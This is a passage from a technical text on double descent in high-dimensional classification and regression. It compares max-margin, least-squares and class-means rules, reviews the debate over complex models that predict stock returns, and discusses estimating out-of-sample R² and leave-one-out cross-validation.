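With a fixed isotropic signal, the error of the max-margin rule falls steadily as n grows, up to the separability threshold. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found this in theory and in simulations with 800 features in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*. They studied labels drawn with a probability that depends on x·β, a different model from the mixture. As p/n grows without limit, the error rises to 50%. Classification error is bounded, so it need not fall just past its threshold, unlike the risk of minimum-norm least squares in regression.

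Any second descent in p must then come from features that add new signal. Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on only the first p of d relevant features. In one version every feature contributes equally, and in the other the captured share of the signal is 1 − (1 + p/n)^(−γ), so later features matter less. For the mixture model they simulated 200 observations and 600 features, averaging over 500 data sets, and for logistic labels they ran gradient descent with 150 fitted features. The theory closely matched both sets of results. As p grew, the error followed a U-shaped curve below the separability threshold, then fell again just past it.

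The model size with the lowest error depends on how much each feature contributes. When all features contributed equally, the lowest error was in the separable range at every signal strength tested. With quickly diminishing contributions (γ = 5), it could occur among the smaller models, and the error curve past the threshold was U-shaped.

They also report that more training data can hurt classification, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. With equal contributions, a larger n lowered the error at every model size. With diminishing contributions and p = 0.4d, the error was lowest at n = d/3 and highest at n = d. But this comparison changes the problem along with the sample size, because their formula ties the captured signal to p/n. With γ = 2, the same p features hold 79% of the signal at n = d/3 and only 49% at n = d.

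### What the margin says about the error

Wider margins don't mean better predictions in these models, although textbook theory suggests they do. It bounds a classifier's test error by a multiple of √(p/n) divided by its margin. Deng and colleagues found that the normalised margin changed monotonically as p grew, while the test error followed a U-shaped curve.

Montanari and colleagues saw the same thing with 400 observations and 800 equally relevant features. Past the separability threshold, the error fell until the model included all 800 features and then rose as they added useless ones, while the margin kept widening. In the isotropic, fully specified model, adding observations lowers both the error and the margin, so a smaller margin accompanies a lower error. They also computed the textbook bound on the error, which never fell below 100% even after they dropped its constant factor of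 4.

The two equations above suggest why. At ten coefficients per observation, the maximum margin is 3.04 with an SNR of 0.25 and 3.00 with purely random labels, so in this range the margin depends mostly on how many spare dimensions the classifier has.

### Least squares on the labels

Least squares ignores the fact that the responses are labels, but it is a perfectly usable classifier. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, derive its limiting error. For the mixture model, in terms of δ, the error is Q(r cos φ) with

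cos²φ = δ(1 − δ)r²/(1 + δr²) when δ < 1,

cos²φ = (δ − 1)r²/(1 + δr²) when δ > 1.

For a weak signal, these are close to the cosine formulas for regression. At n = p, the cosine is zero at every signal strength, so the classification error peaks at 50%, the same as random guessing, whereas the risk in regression is infinite.

More data can therefore still increase the error. Below the threshold, the error is lowest at δ = 1/(1 + √(1 + SNR)), which is 472 observations for an SNR of 0.25 and 1,000 coefficients. The error then rises from 45.3% to 50% as the number of observations increases to 1,000.

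Kini and Thrampoulidis compared the two losses on logistic labels and on mixture data, with features of diminishing importance. The square-loss curve peaks at n = p, while the logistic-loss curve has a much gentler kink at the separability threshold, where n is at least 2p. With more coefficients than observations, logistic loss was always better in their plots. With enough observations for the ordinary logistic fit to exist, the two were almost indistinguishable. Neither loss was better overall once they chose the best p for each. On logistic labels, logistic loss had the lowest error at γ = 2 and square loss had the lowest error at γ = 5.

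Mai and Liao prove that, for mixture data, square loss gives the lowest error among unpenalised fits that exist and are unique, across a wide class of smooth losses that includes logistic loss. Square loss is also best when each loss has its own optimal ridge penalty. The result is proved for the mixture model, and other work that they cite found square loss slightly suboptimal when the labels follow a logistic model. The result also doesn't cover the maximum-margin rule, which is the limiting direction of a fit whose weights never converge.

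### The difference of class means

A still simpler rule averages the training points after multiplying each by its label:

b = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

With equally large classes, this is half the difference between the two class means. Substituting xᵢ = yᵢμ + zᵢ gives b = μ plus an average of n independent noise vectors. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, use this decomposition to analyse the rule. The noise has variance 1/n in each of p directions, so its squared length is about p/n = 1/δ, and it is nearly perpendicular to μ. The squared length of b is then r² + 1/δ, of which r² lies along μ. Hence

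cos²φ = r²/(r² + 1/δ) = δr²/(1 + δr²).

This expression has no peak. Least squares has a lower squared cosine, equal to the same expression multiplied by 1 − δ below the threshold and by 1 − 1/δ above it.

On a given data set, this rule does worse than guessing when the inner product of b and μ is negative. The inner product is Gaussian with mean r² and variance r²/n, so this happens with probability exactly Q(√(n·SNR)). With 100 observations, the probability is 16% at an SNR of 0.01 and negligible at an SNR of 0.25.

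Ridge regression on the labels connects this rule to least squares. As the penalty grows without limit, the coefficients shrink to zero, but their direction approaches that of the difference of class means. Mai and Liao show that for isotropic features an infinite penalty is best, for other losses as well as square loss. In *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) found that regularisation can sometimes reach the lowest error any method could achieve. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), Mignacco and colleagues found that an infinite penalty is best for balanced classes at every ratio of n to p, with either square loss or hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

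The reason lies in how each method weights the training points. Every rule discussed here is a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with some weights. In Mai and Liao's formula for isotropic features, the squared cosine is

r²/(r² + w/δ),

where w is the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. The smallest possible w is 1, which requires equal weights, and an infinite penalty produces exactly that. Unequal weights average the noise less efficiently. The formulas for the maximum-margin and minimum-norm rules fit the same pattern. At an SNR of 0.25 and δ = 1/2, w is 1.66 for the maximum margin and 2.13 for least squares. At n = p it is 2.29 for the maximum margin and infinite for least squares.

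When the noise is isotropic with known variance, the sum of the yᵢxᵢ is a sufficient statistic for μ, so no rule can do better without prior information about the direction of μ.

### One weak signal at several sample sizes

The next table gives limiting errors for an SNR of 0.25, where the best linear rule is wrong 30.9% of the time.

| n/p | Difference of class means | Maximum margin | Least squares |
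|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.9% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 44.7% | 45.3% |
| 0.9 | 41.5% | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 35.5% | not separable | 36.9% |

The maximum-margin rule beats least squares up to about 1.7 observations per coefficient. Its advantage is large near n = p and very small when n is small. Above that ratio least squares is better, even though the data remain separable up to 2.34. The difference of class means beats both in every row.

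Every entry except one beats guessing, including rows where regression at the same SNR did far worse than predicting zero. The gains are small, however. At ten coefficients per observation, all three rules classify about 53% of cases correctly, and it would take a test set of over a thousand cases to distinguish that from guessing.

The advantage of the class-means rule depends on the features being isotropic. If the features are correlated or have unequal variances, a large penalty usually turns the rule away from the best direction. In Mai and Liao's example with correlated features, 900 observations and 300 coefficients, the best penalty for logistic regression was finite.

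Minsker and colleagues give cases where interpolation beats the class means. They simulated 30 observations of 500 features, repeating each setting 1,000 times. With variances spread evenly between 0 and 1, interpolation, two ridge fits and the class means performed alike. With three features of variance 1 and the rest at 0.01, interpolation did best. The class means carry all the noise of the three high-variance features, whereas an interpolating fit gives those features little weight but loses a few observations' worth of information.

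In another experiment, they raised the variance of 15 randomly chosen features to 1,000 in the training data only. The class means then failed to predict the labels, but the interpolating rule still classified well. Their theory requires that μ not lie mostly along the high-variance directions, whereas in regression the favourable case is when the signal does lie along them.

### When the two interpolating rules coincide

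In the first row of the table, the maximum-margin and least-squares rules have the same error to the precision shown. With enough coefficients they become the same rule.

The minimum-norm fit is b = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where the αᵢ are the entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. It satisfies the constraints of the maximum-margin problem, and it is the shortest vector that does so if and only if, as Minsker and colleagues recount from earlier work,

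yᵢαᵢ > 0 for every i.

If some yᵢαᵢ is negative, the fit pulls that point back towards the boundary, and letting it move further out would shorten b. This happens to the point (2, 1) in the small example, where the weights are 3 and −1. If all the weights are positive, the fit pulls no point back, and every training point is a support vector.

When p is much larger than n, XXᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix, for the same reason as with the junk features, so αᵢ is close to yᵢ/p, which has the right sign. But every αᵢ must have the right sign, and with more observations there are more chances for one to have the wrong sign. Minsker and colleagues prove that, for isotropic features and class centres that are not too far apart, the two rules coincide with probability at least 1 − 1/n if p exceeds a constant times n log n. Earlier proofs for this model needed p to be of order n^(3/2),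 up to logarithms.

In the maximum-margin equations, the share of training points that are support vectors equals the probability that G is below c. At an SNR of 0.25, this share is 47% at δ = 2, 83% at δ = 1/2 and 99.8% at δ = 0.1. With 1,000 observations, the expected number of points off the margin drops below one at roughly 11,000 coefficients.

Once the weights are nearly equal, both rules are also close to the difference of class means. For a fixed signal, the region where all three agree is therefore the region where their accuracy is close to chance.

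### Log loss brings length back

Many uses of a classifier need a probability, not just a label. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the label that occurred. A constant forecast of one half always has a log loss of log 2, about 0.693, and is the counterpart of the null estimator.

Logistic regression gives the label +1 probability 1/(1 + exp(−x·b)). As Kini and Thrampoulidis note, the set of minimisers of the training loss is unbounded on separable data, so training without a penalty pushes every forecast towards 0 or 1. Forecasts for new points on the wrong side of the boundary are then confident and wrong. If b has length L and a new point lies at distance d on the wrong side, its log loss is log(1 + exp(Ld)), which is more than Ld. The average log loss on new data is therefore at least L times the average of d, counting d as zero for points on the correct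 side. If the classifier makes any errors, this bound grows without limit as L does, so the fit's log loss eventually exceeds that of a constant forecast of one half by any given amount.

At an SNR of 0.25 and δ = 1/2, the maximum-margin direction predicts the correct label 55.3% of the time. The next table shows the expected log loss on new data when b points in that direction, for different lengths of b.

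| Length of b | Log loss on new data |
|---|---|
| 0 (constant forecast of one half) | 0.693 |
| 0.26 (the best length) | 0.684 |
| 0.54 | 0.693 |
| 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 3.4 |

All the rows with a positive length classify every point identically. The maximum-margin problem, which requires signed scores of at least 1, returns a length of 0.91. At that length the fit already does worse than the constant forecast, even though it gives the correct class a probability of only 73% at many training points. Gradient descent increases the length further, but only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Early stopping or a ridge penalty can keep b near a useful length. The break-even length is about twice the best one, much as with the single multiplier in regression, and even at the best length this direction improves on the constant forecast by only about 1%.

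## A disputed case: forecasting stock returns

Monthly stock returns are a hard test for minimum-norm least squares because the signal is very weak and ninety years of data contain only about 1,100 observations of the market. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more coefficients than observations do better. Its most striking result comes from fitting 12,000 features to 12 months of returns. Critics have replied that such a model learns almost nothing from the returns and that its trading profits have another source.

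### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

The raw data are 15 standard predictors of the US stock market, such as the dividend-price ratio, interest rates, inflation and last month's return. In the working-paper version, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) turn them into random Fourier features. Each pair of features is sin(2ω·g) and cos(2ω·g), where g is the vector of predictors and ω is a vector of 15 random Gaussian numbers. Every month they regress the previous 12 returns on these features, without an intercept, and forecast the next return. The largest model uses 6,000 draws of ω, which give 12,000 features, so δ = 12/12,000 = 0.001.

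They judge the forecasts mainly by a trading strategy that holds an amount of the market equal to the forecast. If the forecast is f and the return is y, the strategy earns fy. Its Sharpe ratio is its mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually multiplied by √12 to annualize it.

With little or no penalty, the Sharpe ratio dips near p = n, where the strategy's volatility spikes, then rises with the number of features. It generally exceeds 0.4 for the largest models. Part of this performance comes from owning shares, so Kelly and colleagues also regress the strategy's returns on the market's. The intercept, called alpha, is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain. Its t-statistic is between 2.6 and 2.9 for the largest models, depending on the penalty. The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample.

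The out-of-sample R², measured against a forecast of zero, is well below zero for most of the models. The next table gives three results for 12-month windows.

| Model | Coefficients | Penalty λ | Out-of-sample R² | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15 | none | −9,764% | −0.11 |
| Linear | 15 | 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 |
| Random features | 12,000 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |

The first model has 15 coefficients and 12 observations, so it is close to the interpolation threshold. The second model predicts worse than zero but has almost the same Sharpe ratio as the third.

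### How a forecast can lose to zero and still make money

Expanding the squared error (y − f)² and averaging gives the out-of-sample R² against zero:

(2 × mean of fy − mean of f²)/(mean of y²).

The mean of fy is the strategy's mean return, and the mean of f² is its average squared position. Forecasts that are too large, like a coefficient vector that is too long, can have a larger squared error than a forecast of zero even if they tend to have the right sign. The Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the forecasts' overall scale, because multiplying them all by a positive constant multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of fy by that same constant.

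If forecasts f and returns y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the variance of fy is (mean of f²)(mean of y²) + (mean of fy)². The monthly Sharpe ratio is then ρ/√(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between f and y. For weak forecasts, this is nearly ρ.

The same formulas explain why the Sharpe ratio can rise with the number of features. A theoretical example from Kelly and colleagues has an SNR of 0.2 and ten relevant isotropic features per observation, and the analyst uses only p of the P relevant features. These p features carry a share p/P of the signal, and past the threshold the minimum-norm fit retains a fraction n/p of that share. Multiplying the total signal r² by both fractions gives a mean return of r²n/P, which doesn't depend on p. Extra features reduce the noise in the fit, which makes the strategy less volatile and so raises its Sharpe ratio.

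| Features used per observation | Mean return (σ² = 1) | R² against zero | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | −95% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −21% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −7.6% | 0.17 |

Every fit in the table predicts worse than zero, as it must at an SNR below 1, but all of them make money on average. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the best ridge penalty at each model size, both the R² and the Sharpe ratio rise with the number of features, provided that the features in use are not too strongly correlated with the missing ones.

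A positive Sharpe ratio is therefore much easier to achieve than a positive R². In this theory it still requires some information about β, because the market's mean return is assumed to be zero. Real stock markets have a positive mean return, so even a constant positive forecast has a positive Sharpe ratio, equal to that of holding shares, which was about 0.5 over this period.

### The mechanical link to momentum

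Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, starts from the formula for the fit. When p exceeds n, the forecast at a new feature vector x is

xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

which is a weighted sum of the training returns in y. The weights depend only on the features, and they are roughly larger for past months whose features resemble the current ones.

With random Fourier features, this resemblance has a simple form. Since sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), the inner product of two months' features is a sum of terms cos(2ω·(g − g′)). Averaged over the Gaussian draws of ω, each term equals

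exp(−2‖g − g′‖²).

Two months are similar if their 15 predictors are close, and the similarity falls quickly with distance. Dividend-price ratios and interest rates change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are usually the latest ones. The forecast is then an average of recent returns with the most weight on the newest, so the strategy follows momentum, buying more after the market has risen. If the predictors have recently been volatile, even last month's values are far from this month's, so all the weights shrink and the strategy reduces its position. It behaves in both ways whether or not momentum or volatility is related to future returns.

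(The original study also rescales each feature within the window, which changes the similarities slightly. Nagel found that a simple adjustment to the formula reproduces its forecasts with a correlation of 0.93.)

He then wrote down a rule with no fitted coefficients. It weights the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the weighted sum by the average recent variance of the predictors. The information ratio, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the returns that the market doesn't explain, is 0.39 for this rule and 0.26 for the minimum-norm fit with 12,000 features. After controlling for the rule's returns, the fit's alpha falls by about two thirds and its t-statistic drops from 2.4 to 0.9. The rule also explains the smaller position before recessions, since its weights are largest when the predictors are calm, and calm periods mostly fall outside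 recessions.

Two experiments test whether the fit learns from the returns. In the first, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The fit still gave recent returns positive weights and now lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The loss has a t-statistic of only −1.8, so it is not conclusive on its own, but the algebra already shows that changing the returns cannot change the weights.

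In the second, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroys most of the information the predictors could hold about returns but preserves their slow movement and changes in volatility. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

Kelly and Malamud replied to the critics in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). By Nagel's account, they ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy did not work on them. He answers that their predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility timing that he considers half of the effect. His sign-flipping test preserves volatility timing.

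They also object that his rule is an unfair benchmark because he derived it from their results after the fact (recounted in Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*). This is a reasonable reply to the claim that investors could have used the rule all along, but it doesn't affect the argument about where the weights come from.

### The intercept and the averaging of forecasts

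Buncic (2025) modifies the original procedure in *Simplified: A Closer Look at the Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. According to Guo and colleagues, the advantage of large models disappears when he includes an intercept and combines the forecasts differently.

Buncic's second change is to average the forecasts across random draws of the features, then measure the performance of the single resulting strategy. The original study draws 1,000 sets of features, measures the performance of the strategy each set produces, and averages those measurements. Berk (2023) had already objected that no investor could earn such an average Sharpe ratio. Averaging the forecasts first helps small models most, because their forecasts depend heavily on which features are drawn.

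Nagel reports Kelly and Malamud's reply that averaging many small models effectively produces one large model. This is a good reply, because an average of 1,000 fits with 100 features each uses 100,000 features, so its success can't count as evidence for simplicity. On either view, the dispute affects the left end of the performance curve, where models have few features. At 12,000 features the draws hardly differ, so the order of averaging makes little difference.

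Kelly and Malamud argue that leaving out the intercept is harmless because the mean monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues point out that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility. These scaled returns have a mean of 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

They also explain why omitting the intercept did so little visible damage. Many of the features hardly change within a 12-month window, so they behave like a column of constants, and their coefficients absorb the average return. Subtracting each feature's average within the window removes this substitute intercept. Over 1931–2020, this lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.40 to 0.18 for the minimum-norm fit, and from 0.46 to 0.12 for ridge with λ = 1,000. The remaining performance comes from changes in the predictors. For the minimum-norm fit, its alpha has a t-statistic of 1.67 over the whole period and 0.26 since 1975.

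### Noisy predictors and small samples

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) argue in *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* that errors in measuring the predictors limit what complex models can gain. These features are sensitive to such errors. Suppose two months have identical true predictors, but each of the 15 measurements has an independent error of a tenth of a standard deviation. By the similarity formula above, their average similarity falls from 1 to about 0.56.

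Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, derives limits on learning from information theory. Nagel summarises the result as showing that nobody can learn complex predictive relationships from samples this small. (Kelly and Malamud respond in detail to both papers, according to Guo and colleagues.)

Nagel reaches a similar conclusion with a direct calculation. He assumes isotropic features, a correct model, and the SNR of 0.2 from the original study's example. With 12 observations and 12,000 features, the minimum-norm strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio below 0.02, and it would reach only about 0.1 if returns contained no noise. Twelve observations determine β along only 12 of 12,000 directions, so the cosine between the fit and β is at most about √(12/12,000), or 0.03, and the monthly Sharpe ratio cannot be much higher. The reported information ratios are around 0.3.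 With 1,200 features, the theoretical Sharpe ratio could reach that level only if the features predicted returns perfectly.

This calculation assumes that the coefficients have no preferred direction. If β lay mostly along a few high-variance directions of the features, we could estimate much more of it from 12 observations. But Kelly and colleagues' theory makes the same assumption, so it cannot explain the profits either.

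### Comparison with the historical average

Guo and colleagues reran the study with an intercept, using the same 15 predictors and 12,000 features, and averaged the forecasts over 100 sets of random draws. With an intercept, a very large penalty shrinks the forecast to the mean return of the 12-month training window instead of to zero. They use that mean as their benchmark.

| Method | R², 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio | R², 1975–2020 | Sharpe ratio |
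|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm fit | −0.02 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Ridge, λ = 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Ridge, cross-validated λ | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| 12-month average | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Holding the market | – | 0.46 | – | 0.56 |

The minimum-norm fit does slightly worse than the average in both periods, with a nearly identical Sharpe ratio. Over the full sample, its alpha has a t-statistic of 3.18 relative to the market, but only 1.46 after controlling for a strategy that trades on the 12-month average. Since 1975, every strategy in the table has done worse than holding the market.

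The same control accounts for the momentum rules' returns. None of the rules tested on a 12-month window, including Nagel's, has a significant alpha once the regression includes the 12-month average. Investors used that average long before this debate, so the objection about hindsight doesn't apply to it.

Their theory covers the case in which every true slope is zero. The best penalty is then infinite, and the minimum-norm fit shows the double descent that pure noise always produces, with a risk that vanishes as p grows. (The paper misprints the general bias term, which should be r²(1 − δ). With zero slopes the error has no effect.)

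They conclude that the very large fit reduces to the historical average, but their results show that it only comes close. The table shows a loss of 1–2%, whereas 12,000 isotropic features with no signal would give a variance of about 0.1% of σ². The features are all functions of the same 15 slow-moving variables. As more are added, the similarities between months approach exp(−2‖g − g′‖²), not zero, so the fit always keeps some dependence on the predictors. Over the full sample, the returns of the strategy using the fit have a correlation of 0.86, not 1, with those of the strategy using the average.

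Cross-validation chose the largest available penalty in 47.68% of months. This is weak evidence for zero slopes, though Guo and colleagues take it as support. In each window, they fit the model to 11 months and validate it on the remaining month. The largest penalty tends to win whenever the fit's forecast and the actual return fall on opposite sides of the training average. That happens about half the time with no signal and only slightly less often with a weak one, so we would expect a rate like 47.68% in either case.

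Their test with randomised predictors is more informative. In each window, they kept the returns but replaced the features with those from a randomly chosen block of consecutive months, then refitted the model with cross-validation. They compared the real predictors with 100 of these random versions. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, which equalled the average of the random versions and fell at their 33rd percentile. They also gave a lower R² than any of the random versions.

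Even with random predictors, the alpha relative to the market usually had a t-statistic above 2.8, so a significant alpha in this design is not evidence that the predictors work. The percentiles matter less than the averages, because the Sharpe ratios of the random versions differ by only about 0.01. They are probably this similar because most of the forecasts are close to the 12-month average.

### What changes if the benchmark is zero

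Kelly and colleagues measure R² against a forecast of zero, while Guo and colleagues measure it against the 12-month average. This explains why ridge with λ = 1,000 has an R² of 0.6% in one study and 0.00 in the other. Heavy shrinkage pulls the forecast towards zero if the model has no intercept, and towards the average if it has one.

The 12-month average is an easier benchmark to beat in squared error than zero. A mean of 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5 over about 90 years implies a true mean of roughly 0.15 standard deviations per month. Forecasting zero ignores that mean and adds its square, about 2.3% of the variance, to the error. Estimating the mean from 12 independent observations adds 1/12 of the variance, or 8.3%. The average's error is therefore larger by about 6% of the variance. It would need around 43 months of data to break even, which follows from the rule n > p/SNR for a single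 coefficient, the intercept.

The minimum-norm fit with an intercept predicts about 1% worse than the average and, by the same calculation, about 7% worse than zero. Positive correlation between successive returns, which made the average more accurate before 1975, would narrow these gaps. The Sharpe ratios don't depend on the benchmark.

### Sparse and dense portfolios

Interpolation looks better in the related problem of choosing a portfolio of many stocks. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) constructs as many as 360,000 factors, each a portfolio whose weights depend on characteristics of the stocks. It finds that out-of-sample Sharpe ratios rise with the number of factors, even when there are far more factors than months of data.

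In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) extend this design to 432 million candidate factors with training windows of 180 months. They look for a combination of factors that returns exactly 1 in every training month. They compare the dense minimum-norm solution with the sparse minimum-ℓ1 solution, which needs at most 180 factors.

The dense portfolio does better at lower complexity, but its performance levels off while the sparse one keeps improving. At the largest size, the sparse portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 3.53 for the dense one. Afsharhajari and Li call the final advantage modest. Over thirty years, a Sharpe ratio this high would have a standard error of about 0.2, although comparing the portfolios over the same months gives a more precise estimate of their difference. The change in ranking is also informative because it happens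 far beyond 1,000 factors per month, the largest number in the dense study.

The signal here is strong, so neither result shows that interpolation works at a low SNR. When the constant 1 is regressed on portfolio returns, a portfolio with monthly Sharpe ratio S, scaled to fit best, has an R² of S²/(1 + S²). An annual Sharpe ratio of 3.53 is 1.02 a month, which gives an R² of about 51% and an SNR just above 1. For a market-timing strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.47, the same formula gives an R² under 2%.

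Nagel also treats the portfolio problem differently from market timing. In the portfolio problem, a 12-month window would still produce something like momentum, because the most similar observations would often be the same stock's own recent months. But Sharpe ratios in this literature are substantially higher with 360 months than with 12, which suggests that the models learn from the longer data. For market timing, the shortest window does best.

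### What remains in dispute

The 12-month result no longer supports the claim that a very large model extracts a signal from a very small sample. The weights on past returns follow from algebra, random predictors do as well as real ones, and the theory behind the original study predicts far smaller profits. Nagel reproduced the profits exactly, so they are not a calculation error, but almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

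Results for longer windows are more open to dispute. With 120 months, the alpha of the minimum-norm fit in Guo and colleagues has a t-statistic of 2.25, even after controlling for the historical average. They discount it partly because it is not significant in either half of the sample. But halving a sample divides the expected t-statistic by √2, which gives 1.6, close to the actual values of 1.52 and 1.47. Their randomised predictors are a better reason for doubt. With a cross-validated penalty, the t-statistic is 1.90 for the actual predictors and averages 1.72 for random ones.

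Whether other methods or longer samples can predict the market is a separate question. Nagel accepts that a complex model with suitable shrinkage will often beat an arbitrarily simple one, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined forecasts consistently beat the historical average. Shen and Xiu's ridge forecasts of the equity premium are weak evidence that such prediction is possible.

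A failure to predict returns doesn't show that they are unpredictable, either. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) applies ridge regression to up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability, which can be higher than what a fitted model achieves. With 12 observations and 12,000 isotropic features, minimum-norm least squares would have an out-of-sample R² within about 0.1 percentage points of zero even if the true R² were 50%.

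## How to tell from data whether a model beats zero

Analysts can check whether an interpolating fit beats zero by measuring its error on held-out data, since training error can't show this. They can also estimate the SNR, which they rarely know, and apply the rule |δ − 1| < 1/SNR. Both methods give noisy answers when the signal is weak.

### Out-of-sample R² and its benchmark

If f is the model's prediction of a test response y and g is the benchmark's, the out-of-sample R² is

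1 − Σ(y − f)²/Σ(y − g)²,

with both sums over the test cases. Its sign can depend on the benchmark. Suppose the responses have mean 0.3 and variance 1, there are 20 training and 10 test cases, and the model has a mean squared error of 1.07.

| Benchmark | Expected squared error | Model's out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.09 | 1.8% |
| Mean of the training responses | 1.05 | −1.9% |
| Mean of the test responses | 0.90 | −18.9% |

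As with the stock returns, predicting zero adds the squared mean (0.09) to the error, and estimating the mean from 20 responses adds 1/20. The test mean's error is below the variance only because the mean is computed from the same responses it predicts, so no forecaster could have used it.

*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² by comparing the model's squared prediction error with that of the training mean. With n training observations, the training mean's expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the response variance. In the paper's simulations, computing R² separately in each cross-validation fold against that fold's own mean gave values far too low in small samples. Adding up the errors over all folds before taking the ratio removed the bias.

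The slope from regressing the test responses on the predictions, without an intercept, estimates the best single multiplier for the fit. A slope between 0 and 1/2 therefore suggests that the fit has a useful direction but predicts worse than zero because its norm is too large.

### The noise in a small R²

A model that beats zero can still have a negative R² on a small test set. For example, with a population R² of 10% and twenty observations per coefficient, least squares has a true out-of-sample R² of 5.3%. If the response variance is 1, the predictions have variance 0.1 + 0.9/19 = 0.147 and covariance 0.1 with the response. For Gaussian data and m test cases, the standard error of the estimated R² is about 0.72/√m. With 100 test cases this is 7.2 percentage points, so nearly a quarter of such test sets would give a negative R². It takes about 750 test cases for the true value to be two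 standard errors above zero.

Well-shrunk forecasts vary less, but their possible improvement over zero is also smaller. If the true R² of such a forecast is small, the standard error of the R² estimated from m test cases is about 2√(R²/m), so reaching two standard errors takes about 16/R² test cases. That is 1,600 cases for an R² of 1%, and roughly 15,000 for the best ridge fit at an SNR of 0.05 and δ = 1/2, which explains 0.11% of the variance.

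Hawinkel and colleagues estimate the standard error of R² from the variances of the two squared errors and the correlation between them, which is close to 1 when the features are useless. They used this standard error to test whether gene activity predicts ten traits of rapeseed and maize plants, with about 60 plants of each species and 5,000 genes. For nine traits, the standard error was between 15 and 29 percentage points. R² was significantly above zero for only three traits, and even an estimate of 30% for husk leaf length was not significant.

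They also point out that a model can do significantly better than chance in a permutation test and still predict worse than the mean. The test shuffles the responses, refits the model many times and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. The shuffled fits have an R² below zero because fitting useless features adds error, so a model can beat them with a negative R² of its own.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

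Cross-validation needs no separate test set, but it fits each model to fewer observations than the final model uses, which can change the risk a lot near n = p. With 1,100 observations, 1,000 coefficients and r² = σ² = 1, minimum-norm least squares has an expected risk of 10.1. Ten-fold cross-validation fits it to 990 observations at a time, which raises the expected risk to 110. With leave-one-out cross-validation, the expected risk of each fit is 10.2.

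Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't require n separate fits. For ridge regression with fitted values ŷᵢ, its error is

CV(λ) = (1/n) Σ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ)]²,

where S = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ is the matrix that turns the responses into fitted values. For an interpolating fit this formula breaks down, because every yᵢ − ŷᵢ and every 1 − Sᵢᵢ is zero. Hastie and colleagues get around this by rewriting both in terms of (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹. Each then contains a factor nλ, which cancels, and letting λ go to zero leaves

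CV(0) = (1/n) Σ [((XXᵀ)⁻¹y)ᵢ/((XXᵀ)⁻¹)ᵢᵢ]².

We can check this by adding a second input (1, 0) with response 3 to the running example, which has input (1, 2) and response 5. Then (XXᵀ)⁻¹ has diagonal entries 0.25 and 1.25, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (0.5, 2.5). The leave-one-out errors are the ratios 0.5/0.25 and 2.5/1.25, which both equal 2. Refitting gives the same errors. The first observation alone gives coefficients (1, 2), which predict 1 instead of 3, and the second alone gives (3, 0), which predict 3 instead of 5. Every fit has zero training error, but the leave-one-out mean squared error is 4, compared with 17 for predicting zero.

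Hastie and colleagues also prove that one can choose the ridge penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation. They assume isotropic features with independent entries and random coefficients with equal variances. As n and p grow in a fixed ratio, CV(λ) − σ² converges to the limiting risk of ridge, uniformly over any bounded range of penalties that excludes zero. If that range contains the best penalty, 1/(δ·SNR), the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error has the same limiting risk. The same holds for generalised cross-validation, which replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average of all of them.

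The condition on the range of penalties matters when the signal is weak, because weak signals need a large penalty. A range chosen for a strong signal may stop below half the best penalty, where ridge can predict worse than zero.

### A penalty at the top of the range

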